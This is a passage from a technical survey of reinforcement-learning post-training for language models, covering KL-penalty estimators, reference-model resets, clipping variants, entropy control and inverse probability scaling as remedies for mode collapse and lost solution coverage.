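| Each wrong response | 0 | 0.01 | −0.007 | falls |

The average reward is 0.74, so the best response has an advantage of 0.26 and the second-best has 0.16. But the policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the response's probability, so the second-best response's logit rises more. The best response's logit rises by less than the probability-weighted average change of 0.067, so its probability falls. If training continues in small steps with exact gradients, the average reward climbs to about 0.88 while the best response's probability falls from 0.20 to about 0.13, and then that probability recovers.

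Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this temporary loss can be exponentially large. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see a best response, which is 1 divided by its probability when there is one prompt. A larger number means worse coverage. Their Theorem 2.1 says that for any small shortfall ε, up to 1/64, there is a problem with a single prompt on which

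- the base model needs at most six samples, on average, to give a best response;
- expected reward rises throughout the first phase of training, while the number of samples needed grows to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor; and
- the policy needs at least on the order of that number, divided by α√ε, of updates before its reward stays within ε of the maximum. Here α is the learning rate.

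Cutting ε to a quarter roughly doubles the exponent. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can be the cause. The gradient almost vanishes because the policy almost never produces the response it needs to learn from.

The theorem holds for a KL penalty of any strength toward the base model. A strong penalty would keep the best response common, but it would also prevent the policy from getting within ε of the maximum reward. Getting that close requires shrinking the penalty coefficient β roughly in proportion to ε. The penalty adds β log(π₀/π) to a response's reward, so with β = 0.001, a response that has become 1,000 times rarer than under the base model gains only 0.007. Coverage has already become exponentially worse by the time the penalty has a strong effect. Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the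 reference model during training, which allows a stronger penalty at each stage.

This is a constructed worst case. It proves that a KL penalty and a base model with good coverage do not guarantee efficient training, but it does not estimate how often real runs fail this way. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because their example is so simple, but the theorem does not prove that.

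The example also needs graded rewards. With one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, every correct response is a best response, so the probability of giving one equals the accuracy, and coverage must improve if reward rises. The danger is therefore clearest with reward models, partial credit or bonuses for style, where a policy can improve for a long time by concentrating on second-best responses. With many prompts, average accuracy can still rise while the model stops solving a few of them, as Yang and Chen and colleagues both observed. This happens because the prompts share weights, which the theorem doesn't account for.

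### Penalties with the wrong gradient

These results assume that the training program applies the penalty correctly, but several common implementations do not. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two ways to estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With u for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's, they are

K1 = −log u and K3 = u − 1 − log u.

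*DeepSeekMath* uses the K3 estimate. Both estimates give the right KL divergence on average, but that does not ensure an accurate gradient. Changing the weights changes the estimate for each response and also how often the policy gives that response. Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the change in the estimate, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the change in how often each response occurs.

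| Estimate | Where it goes | Average gradient | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
| K3 | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | that of a different penalty | stable |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient is the gradient of the policy's log-probability. This gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities must add up to 1. The penalty therefore adds noise to training without pulling the policy toward the reference model.

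When K3 is in the loss, as in GRPO, its gradient for a sampled token is (1 − u) times the gradient of the token's log-probability, where u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Averaged over tokens sampled from the policy, the term without u is zero. In the term with u, the policy's probability cancels, so each token is weighted by the reference model's probability. The result is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), at each position. GRPO therefore penalizes the forward divergence, although its objective states the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π₀).

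The best policy depends on the order of the two models in the divergence. For a penalty on the forward divergence, GX-Chen and colleagues give the optimum βπ₀(y)/(λ − r(y)), which has the same form as the ideal update of Huang, Yan and colleagues, with the reference model in place of the old policy. A difference in reward then concentrates the policy far less. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the better one becomes 20 times as likely with β = 0.01, compared with 22,000 times under the usual penalty. With β = 0.001, the ratio is 200 instead of 10⁴³. These figures are for a single choice, whereas a long response involves many. GRPO applies the penalty only at positions that the policy reaches, so the penalty does little to preserve a solution once the policy has stopped producing its opening.

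The forward penalty also relies on rare samples. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.20 in the reference model to 0.001 in the policy, u is 200, which gives a strong pull back toward the reference model. But this pull occurs only when the policy samples the token, about once in every 1,000 visits to the position.

Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with β between 0.05 and 1. After 250 steps with β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward outscored the one with K3 in the loss by 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions outside the training data, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science. Raising β lowered performance under both stable settings.

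The penalty was more useful when the samples came from outdated copies of the model, as often happens in large systems that generate and train at the same time. On Countdown puzzles, runs without a penalty became unstable, while K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable with β = 0.005. No combination of estimator and placement gives an exactly correct gradient in that setting. These experiments measured average accuracy, so they don't show which implementations preserve alternative solutions. They also make earlier comparisons harder to interpret, since a test of "the KL penalty" may have used an implementation whose gradient averaged to zero or matched a different objective.

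### Restraining only the correct answers

An ordinary KL penalty charges a policy for becoming more accurate. The divergence from the reference model splits in the same way as entropy does:

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(accuracy) + ρ KL(correct) + (1 − ρ) KL(wrong).

The first term compares how often the two models are right, and the other terms compare how the models distribute their responses among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. In the example with A and B, the whole 2.30 nats comes from the rise in accuracy. The proportions among the correct answers have not changed, so KL(correct) is zero.

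Huang, Yan and colleagues therefore penalise only KL(correct), a method they call conditional KL. For each correct response y in a group, they calculate d = log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the policy's gain in log-probability over the reference model. They then subtract β(d − d̄) from the reward, where d̄ is the average d of the group's correct responses. Wrong responses carry no penalty.

If A and B have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, both are ten times as likely as in the reference model, so their values of d are equal and the penalty is zero. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, d is 2.39 for A and 0.69 for B. In a group with one A and one B, A then loses 0.85β of reward and B gains 0.85β. This correction acts on the ratio between the answers and does not stop the policy from becoming more accurate.

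Huang, Yan and colleagues tested conditional KL on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in GRPO runs of up to 20 passes over a set of competition problems. With a coefficient of 1, it preserved about as much entropy among correct responses as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and its accuracy was higher throughout. Without a penalty, the model did better on problems similar to its training data, but its pass@k collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. Conditional KL had higher pass@k than ordinary KL on all three test sets.

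This experiment comes closest, among those on fixed-reference penalties, to testing whether a penalty prevents mode collapse in a long run, because it tracks the distribution of correct answers over many passes. However, it covers only one small model with one seed, and entropy among correct responses reflects differences in wording as well as in strategy. The penalty coefficients are also hundreds of times larger than *DeepSeek-R1*'s 0.001, so the result does not show that the weak penalties in common use would have the same effect.

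The method applies least often on hard problems, because it needs at least two correct responses in a group and these runs sampled four responses per prompt. If the model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of its groups qualify. The method also can't correct an imbalance between two solutions unless both appear among the group's correct responses. When B makes up 2 per cent of correct answers, fewer than 8 per cent of groups with four correct responses include both A and B. Conditional KL can therefore slow the loss of a solution more easily than it can bring one back. Shared weights also limit the method. Huang, Yan and colleagues note that updates to one response still affect others, so even this penalty does not preserve the correct answers perfectly.

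## What changes when the reference model moves

A strong penalty toward a fixed reference model limits accuracy. In the example with answers A and B, the best policy under β = 1 is right only 23 per cent of the time. At that point, increasing the reward further would increase the penalty by as much, so accuracy stops improving. Developers can either weaken the penalty or keep it and move the reference model.

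*Scaling Up RL* explains that ProRL's developers moved the reference model because the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, and the policy changed less and less. It is not obvious how a KL coefficient of 0.0001 could have this effect. With the K3 estimate in the loss, the penalty acts on a sampled token like an extra advantage of β(u − 1), where β is the coefficient and u is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. To match an ordinary advantage of 1, the policy would have to sample a token that it considers 10,000 times less likely than the reference model does. But the updates from the reward partly cancel across a batch, so the penalty could dominate at a smaller ratio.

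### The reset procedure

1. The training program copies the starting model as the reference and trains the policy with a KL penalty toward it.
2. At a reset, the program overwrites the reference with the policy's current weights. The two models are now identical, so the penalty drops to zero.
3. In ProRL's version, the program also clears the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which still contain the pull toward the old reference.
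4. Training continues from the same policy, and the penalty now measures the distance from the new reference.

*DeepSeek-R1* resets the reference model every 400 updates (25 rounds of sampling), which divides its main run into 26 stretches. *ProRL* resets it when validation scores fall or level off, or when the KL divergence jumps.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues count Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models as a further case of resetting the reference, although their training objective has no separate penalty term. The objective trains β log(π/π_ref), the scaled gain in a response's log-probability over the reference, to match the response's reward minus the average reward. The reference is the latest policy, so it is reset with every new batch.

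### Where exact resets lead

Suppose that training reaches the best policy under the penalty before each reset. The first round multiplies every starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second round does the same to the result, which makes the total factor exp(2r/β). After T rounds,

π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(T r(y)/β).

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is also the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/T toward the starting model. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as a single penalty of β = 0.1. The table shows the example with A and B.

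| Rounds at β = 1 | Equivalent single β | Accuracy | KL from the latest reference | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 0.0003 | 2.30 |

By the tenth round the penalty is almost zero, although the policy has moved 2.30 nats from the starting model. Each reset weakens the constraint that keeps the policy near that model, much as the clip's limit compounds from step to step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a single round can change a response's probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Ten rounds can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000, and the limit keeps growing with the number of rounds. In this example the total stops at 2.30 nats only because the policy has almost stopped giving wrong answers.

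Exact resets keep A nine times as likely as B because both earn the same reward. When two strategies succeed at different rates, each round makes the more successful one more likely relative to the other. Exact mirror descent has the same effect because it follows the same formula.

Real training rounds introduce errors, and a reset carries those errors into the new reference. Suppose that sampling noise or feedback has pushed the ratio of A to B from 90:10 to 98:2. A fixed reference would pull the policy back toward 90:10, but after a reset the reference itself is 98:2, so the penalty discourages a return to 90:10.

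Under the forward divergence, which GRPO's usual implementation penalises, the equivalence fails, and repeated resets concentrate the policy much more than a single weaker penalty does. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a single penalty of β = 0.01 makes the better one 20 times as likely as the other, while ten rounds at β = 0.1 make it about 1,500 times as likely.

### The same end point by a safer path

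The coverage-collapse theorem shows that a weak fixed penalty can let the best response almost vanish during training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that resets can avoid this failure, even though they are equivalent to a weaker penalty. The two results are compatible because the equivalence concerns where training ends, and the collapse happens before then.

In the earlier example with a best, a second-best and 20 wrong responses, ordinary gradient steps first lowered the best response's probability from 0.20 to about 0.13. Exact rounds at β = 1 can only raise it, because each round multiplies the best response's probability by a larger factor than any other response's. It reaches 0.24 after one round, 0.48 after ten and 0.98 after 50. A single penalty of β = 0.02 has the same optimum as those 50 rounds, but gradient ascent may take a different path to it.

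Huang, Jiang and colleagues call the general method Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. In each round, the target is the exact optimum relative to the latest reference, and the program trains the next policy to approximate it. Let C be the average number of samples that the starting model needs to produce a best response. Their theorem requires every one of T rounds to satisfy

KL(new policy‖target) ≤ 1/(64 C T² log(eT)).

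The final policy's expected reward is then within β log(2C)/T of the maximum. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

The condition is strict. With C = 6 and β = 1, a run needs 249 rounds to come within 0.01 of the maximum reward, and each round may miss its target by only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats. "Most prompts" here means at least 80 per cent. Yang traced the whole loss at large k to 2 to 3 per cent of problems, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still lose as many problems as ProRL did.

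The theorem itself applies to any sequence of policies that meets the condition. To show that a training algorithm can meet it at reasonable cost, the researchers assume a softmax-linear policy,

π(y | x) ∝ exp(φ(x, y)·θ),

in which the features φ of each prompt and response are frozen and training changes only the weights θ. The reward must be linear in the same features. Every round's target is then a policy that the model can represent exactly, which rules out the difficulty in Dymetman's toy experiment, where the policy could not represent the filtered model.

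Under these assumptions, the number of updates needed by a version of PPO without clipping grows roughly as C/ε³, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. Halving the shortfall multiplies the bound by eight. With a fixed reference, the worst case grows exponentially in 1/√ε. The growth is slower with a moving reference because the strong penalty keeps the policy close to both the reference and the target throughout a round. No response can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times rarer than it is under the target, so the gradient never fades as it does in the collapse.

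The theory doesn't account for language models changing their features during training, and it treats a whole response as one choice. It also requires a penalty coefficient β about as large as the rewards. The coefficients in *DeepSeek-R1* and ProRL are 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a reward of 1, so each of their rounds is much closer to the weak-penalty case. The proof therefore supports strong penalties with frequent resets better than it explains why these two runs worked.

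### What clipping adds

Huang, Jiang and colleagues analyse a version of PPO in which the latest policy is both the sampling policy and the reference. The penalty therefore measures the same distance as the penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested as an alternative to clipping, but in the new analysis the penalty and clipping serve different purposes.

The penalty determines the optimum that each round of training approximates. Without it, the clipped objective has no comparable optimum close to the reference. Clipping limits how much a sample with a large probability ratio can contribute to the reward estimate. Without clipping, if a response has become 50 times more likely since the batch was drawn, its reward counts 50 times as much, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate. With clipping, the number of samples needed for the estimate depends on the clip range rather than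 the largest ratio.

The clip range should be just wide enough to leave the target unclipped, so it should be narrower when the penalty is stronger. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the range is 0.14 to 7.4. These are ratios for whole responses, so they cannot be converted directly into the usual per-token limits of 0.8 and 1.2. In the theory, clipping adds no benefit when the penalty alone keeps the ratios small, as it does for softmax-linear policies. The clipped result assumes that each round finds a near-optimal policy, but does not prove that gradient steps can find one.

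The analysis still doesn't rule out mode collapse, because coverage counts all the best responses together. If A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives A has perfect coverage, so the guarantee holds even if B disappears. The guarantee also doesn't protect a good answer whose reward is slightly below the maximum.

### Resets against a weakening penalty

If resets worked only by weakening the anchor, a developer could get the same result by lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained each policy against a learned reward model and evaluated the results with a larger "gold" reward model, which served as the true reward because it had supplied the preferences for training the smaller one. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model scored above a reference summary.

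| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, none of the fixed penalty coefficients tested, from 0.03 to 0.08, matched a run that used a much stronger penalty and reset the reference model every 200 updates. Another schedule kept the reference fixed and lowered the coefficient to β/i in the i-th stretch of training, which would give the same optimum as resets if every stretch converged. This schedule did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

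After 1,200 updates, the run with resets at β = 0.3 and the run with a fixed β of 0.06 had similar scores from the learned reward model, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher. The learned reward was therefore more accurate on the policy that resets produced. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatness. After each reset, the gradient briefly grew and the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, small changes to the weights mattered less, and the reward model's errors declined. The next round then began from this better region, and its penalty kept the policy nearby, which a fading penalty toward the starting model does not do.

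This explanation fits the measurements, but the comparison with the schedule covers only one small model. The researchers also put the penalty in the loss, as GRPO does, so the two methods may not have had quite the same optimum. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the advantage of resets largely disappeared. With the smallest model, resets won 17.4 per cent of comparisons and a fixed reference won 16.9. The figures were 27.1 and 27.6 with the middle model, and 49.2 and 52.8 with the largest. All these figures measure the quality of responses, so they do not show whether resets preserved more kinds of good summary.

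### A reference that moves continuously

A reference can also follow the policy gradually. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average of the weights:

new reference = c × old reference + (1 − c) × policy.

With c = 1 the reference is fixed, and with c = 0 it copies the policy at each update. They analyse the lag, the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's. Let α be the learning rate and λ a measure of how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change in the weights in a given direction. If the reward's gradient g and λ stay nearly constant, each update turns the lag δ into

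(c − αβλ)δ + αg.

The lag settles only if the factor in front of δ is between −1 and 1, which requires αβλ < 1 + c in every direction. If αβλ exceeds c, the factor is negative and the lag overshoots back and forth.

The same equation implies that, once the lag has settled, the policy moves at a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − c + αβλ) of its speed without a penalty. For a fixed reference (c = 1) this fraction is zero, so training stalls. With c = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01 it is one half, for as long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way. Like resets, an averaged reference therefore slows drift without limiting the total.

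Zhang and Ba trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that ProRL started from on 40,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 52.8 per cent with their method and 50.3 per cent with ordinary GRPO. Pass@16 also rose, so accuracy improved without reducing coverage at 16 attempts. They did not count distinct solutions.

In a second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. The moving reference raised average accuracy from 31.2 to 34.8 per cent. Calculating the forward penalty exactly for the 32 most likely tokens, instead of estimating it from the sampled token alone, added about twice as much, bringing accuracy to 42.3 per cent. With that penalty, updating the reference every ten steps with c = 0.99 worked best and beat a fixed reference.

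Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its weights and restarts the average from the original model. This moves the policy back toward its starting point, whereas a reference reset leaves the policy where it is.

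## Limiting collapse without a reference model

A reference model uses memory and computation, and a penalty for diverging from it preserves the starting model's imbalances. Methods without a reference model limit each update more carefully, control entropy directly, or change which responses earn the most reward.

### Smoother limits on each update

Ordinary clipping gives no gradient to a token that has moved too far in the rewarded direction, so nothing pulls it back. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the clip with a quadratic penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization*, which had worked in simulated control tasks. For a token with probability ratio r and advantage A, they maximise

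L = rA − |A|(r − 1)²/(2ε).

With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the push on the ratio has full strength at r = 1, half strength at 1.1 and none at 1.2, where the ordinary clip would begin to act. Beyond 1.2 the push reverses, and at 1.4 it pulls the ratio back with full strength.

The difference matters only when the optimiser makes several updates on a batch. Çağatan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems without a KL penalty, reusing each batch up to 16 times. GRPO became unstable at about eight reuses and collapsed at 16 in most settings. The quadratic penalty kept training stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

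They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences, with and without a KL penalty toward the starting model. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and Arena-Hard compares its answers with another model's on difficult requests.

| Training | KL penalty | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 59.6 | 6.5 |
| Clip | yes | 47.0 | 21.8 |
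| Clip | no | 44.1 | 22.1 |
| Quadratic penalty | yes | 55.6 | 20.1 |
| Quadratic penalty | no | 54.2 | 22.5 |

Replacing the clip preserved far more instruction-following than adding the KL penalty did. A better local limit can therefore partly substitute for a reference model, at least in protecting an existing skill. The scores do not measure how varied the answers were.

### Limiting probability instead of the ratio

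Qi and colleagues object to using the probability ratio to limit updates. When a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, although the probability has changed by less than 0.001. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 0.19, but the ratio stays within the usual range. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), removes a token's gradient when the policy has moved too far from the sampling policy and the update would move it farther. The simplest version limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The table shows where each rule removes a token's gradient.

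| Probability under the sampling policy | Ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | Maximum change of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

DPPO lets a rare token's probability rise much faster than the ratio clip does, which helps a model explore. But it also lets any token with a probability below 0.15 fall to almost zero in one training step. If a tenth of a model's solutions begin with a particular token, the ratio clip would stop pushing that token's probability down at 0.08, whereas DPPO would have no such floor. DPPO's limit is better for keeping training stable than for preserving uncommon alternatives.

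*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines DPPO's measure with a quadratic penalty in a method called DRPO. DRPO multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability, which puts the turning point at a fixed change in probability, δ, instead of a fixed ratio. It matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings, which covered several models and numerical formats. Training with no limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three, falling from 25 to 17 per cent in one of them.

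Yao and colleagues attribute DRPO's gains mainly to pulling back tokens that have moved too far. However, they give the threshold in these runs as 12.5. If that number is δ, no token could reach it, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The penalty would then alter each gradient by at most 8 per cent and never reverse it, so the experiments would support a very mild correction rather than the pulling back of tokens.

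DPPO's simplest version and DRPO still check only the sampled token, so neither responds in the earlier example, where the sampled token A stays at 0.50 while C falls from 0.20 to 0.001. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers the other tokens by comparing the entropy of the whole next-token distribution under the old and new policies. Its rule discards the token's gradient when the ratio of new to old entropy falls outside 0.95 to 1.05. The ratio in the example is 0.68, so the rule discards the gradient.

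Su and colleagues added this rule to *DAPO* and trained two DeepSeek models on 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight updates per batch. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 53.4 to 55.1 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.3 to 66.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Entropy and gradients also fluctuated less.

A rule that limits the fall in entropy to 5 per cent per training step cannot detect a policy that swaps the probabilities of two outputs, because the swap leaves entropy unchanged. The limit also applies to each step separately, so even if it held exactly, entropy could fall to a tenth of its initial value after 45 steps. All limits that compare the policy only with a recent copy allow small changes to accumulate in this way.

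### Restraining a few influential tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, the two methods from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, act on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For each token in a batch, the training program calculates

(log p − average log p) × (A − average A).

A high value usually marks a likely token with a high advantage, and reinforcing that token would make the policy more certain. Clip-Cov picks a few high-value tokens at random and removes their gradients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings as 0.02 per cent of all tokens, chosen from those with values between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps the gradients of the tokens with the highest values but adds a KL penalty to them. The formula in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) shows that this penalty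 measures the distance from the sampling policy, so KL-Cov needs no reference model.

According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide to the two methods for an open training library, both outperformed GRPO, by 2.0 per cent on average with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. Verma used Clip-Cov on a search agent after other remedies had failed, and entropy settled into a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64.

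Neither method checks whether the entropy it preserves comes from good answers. A token can have a high covariance because reinforcing it would suppress a wrong alternative, and removing its gradient slows useful learning. Clip-Cov also fails when a model stops producing correct answers. Yu and colleagues used it in the 7-billion-parameter run whose accuracy fell to almost zero. Once nearly every response was wrong, most groups had identical rewards and therefore zero advantages. The covariance rule then had almost nothing to act on, and the reward gave no signal for recovery.

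### Why an entropy bonus is a blunt tool

The simplest form of entropy control adds a bonus of β times the entropy H to the training objective. The bonus's gradient on the logit of a token with probability p is −βp(log p + H), which is the same for right and wrong tokens of equal probability.

Suppose token A has a probability of 0.97 and 30 other tokens have 0.001 each, but only one of them, B, leads to another correct answer. An entropy bonus raises all 30 equally, so B gets one thirtieth of the probability A loses. The reward must then push the other 29 back down. A policy can also earn the bonus by varying its wording while keeping the same strategy, because most of the choices in a long response are about wording.

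Petrenko and colleagues use the reward to make this pressure more selective. Their method, REPO-R, multiplies a token's advantage by 1 − ζ log p if it is positive and by 1 + ζ log p if it is negative, where p is the token's probability. With ζ at its maximum of 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 23 per cent more reinforcement in a correct response and 23 per cent less punishment in a wrong one. For a token with a probability of 0.90, the change is only half a per cent. REPO-R still shields some rare mistakes from punishment, but unlike a plain entropy bonus, it gives rare successes extra reinforcement. A variant, REPO-D, is mathematically equivalent to an entropy bonus and mainly saves memory.

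A controller adjusts ζ during training. It records the policy's entropy on the first batch, then doubles ζ whenever entropy is below that level and halves ζ whenever entropy is above it. If entropy stays too high, the controller eventually reverses the sign of ζ. ADAPO similarly adjusts *DAPO*'s upper clip limit. It changes the gap between that limit and 1 by 5 per cent at a time, and keeps the limit between 1.20 and 1.32. Unlike a local limit, these controllers respond to cumulative change, because their target comes from the start of the run.

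Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, vary the entropy target during training. In one schedule, once entropy has fallen to a fifth of its starting value, the clip limits widen for rare tokens that deserve reinforcement. The limits switch back when entropy rises above a ceiling, which drops as training continues.

### What preserving entropy bought

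Petrenko and colleagues compared the methods on AppWorld's simulated apps. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks, with three seeds per method. The last column gives the change in entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint.

| Method | Normal test tasks | Harder test tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with an adaptive entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
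| GRPO with REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| *DAPO* | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| RLOO, one update per batch | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Both controllers improved on the methods they modified. REPO-R also did slightly better than the entropy bonus, though the difference is within the variation between seeds. But RLOO, which had no entropy control and lost over a third of its entropy, performed about as well as ADAPO. Avoiding repeated updates on old samples was therefore about as effective for performance as correcting their effect on entropy.

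On competition mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate when trained with methods that raised its entropy more. With RLOO, entropy rose 28 per cent from its starting level, and the model averaged 53 per cent on the 2024 problems. It scored 46 per cent with ADAPO, which tripled entropy, and 43 per cent with DAPO, which raised it sixfold. Petrenko and colleagues suggest that the model had already practised these problems so much that exploration could help little.

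They argue that entropy over the whole run matters more than entropy at the end. Checkpoints with more total entropy, summed over all earlier steps, had higher test accuracy. This correlation is partly automatic, because the total can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually grows too. Comparisons between complete runs are better evidence. On AppWorld, runs that lost entropy early performed much worse by the end than runs that kept it, whereas entropy differences confined to the last steps had little effect.

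Preserved entropy also seemed to help a model learn a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued from the best checkpoint on the other. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO and especially REPO-R kept improving. The first-stage scores on mathematics had been close, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. However, if each model kept its training method in the second stage, the method may explain some of the gap, since GRPO was also the weakest of the three when training on AppWorld from scratch.

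### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can undo the loss that entropy control tries to prevent. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used rollbacks on a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web and examining images. They roll back only when, over several checks, entropy falls sharply and the average answer score plateaus. Falling entropy alone is not enough, because a model that is still improving may be growing more confident.

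When the trigger fires, the program restores the policy and the optimiser from the last checkpoint before the fall. It then resumes training with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate lowered from 2e-6 to 1.5e-6. In the reported run, the researchers returned to step 20 and trained to step 25. Entropy recovered, KL divergence grew more slowly, and validation accuracy was higher than in the original continuation.

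This evidence comes from one pair of five-step continuations. Tai and colleagues introduced the rollback, the entropy bonus and the lower learning rate together, so we cannot tell whether the rollback was necessary. Their training objective also includes a KL term toward a reference model, although they do not present it as part of the rescue. Rolling back is still a useful idea for long runs because an old checkpoint retains the alternatives that later training suppressed. But if a policy loses a second solution while its entropy and reward stay normal, the alarm will not go off.

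### Paying more for rare outcomes

Sinha and colleagues change the objective so that common answers don't gain probability at the expense of equally good rare ones. Their inverse probability scaling (IPS) divides each response's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. Suppose 16 responses contain 12 copies of correct answer A, three of correct answer B and one wrong answer. Each A gets a reward of 16/12, or 1.33, and each B gets 16/3, or 5.33. The group mean is 2, so the advantage is 3.33 for B and −0.67 for A, even though A is correct. Training shifts probability from A to B until they are equally common.

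In the idealised model with a separate logit z for each outcome, the scaling cancels the factor p that drives the feedback, and

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢΣr,

where Σr is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. Movement stops when pᵢ = rᵢ/Σr, so each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Two correct answers get half each and wrong answers get none.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which language models propose different hypotheses to explain the same observations. A program can list every valid hypothesis, so the share that a model finds directly measures the loss of alternatives. The results are averages over five seeds.

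| Task | GRPO | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large and on the right measure, but all the runs also used a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The results therefore show that IPS helps alongside a reference model, but not whether it can replace one.

The group of responses to each prompt must be large enough to estimate frequencies. With four responses per prompt, IPS found 17.6 per cent of the causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO. With 16, it found 33 to 44 per cent, depending on how Sinha and colleagues capped the scaling.

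They also used IPS to design molecules, with rewards for binding to a target and being easy to synthesise. They compared it with REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning system for molecular design. On one task with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, IPS raised the number of distinct molecules scoring above 0.80 from 5,695 to 7,371, and above 0.85 from 418 to 1,580. On a harder task with 5,000 evaluations, the number above 0.80 rose from 1 to 1,478. Nearly identical molecules count as distinct, so these figures may overstate the variety of designs.

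IPS protects only the differences that its definition of an outcome captures. In a grid experiment with two equally rewarded destinations, it kept both destinations in use, but the policy still settled on a few of the routes to each. If a mathematics problem has one correct final answer and that answer defines the outcome, IPS multiplies every correct response's reward by the same number. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that number, so the update is exactly GRPO's and does not protect a second solution method.

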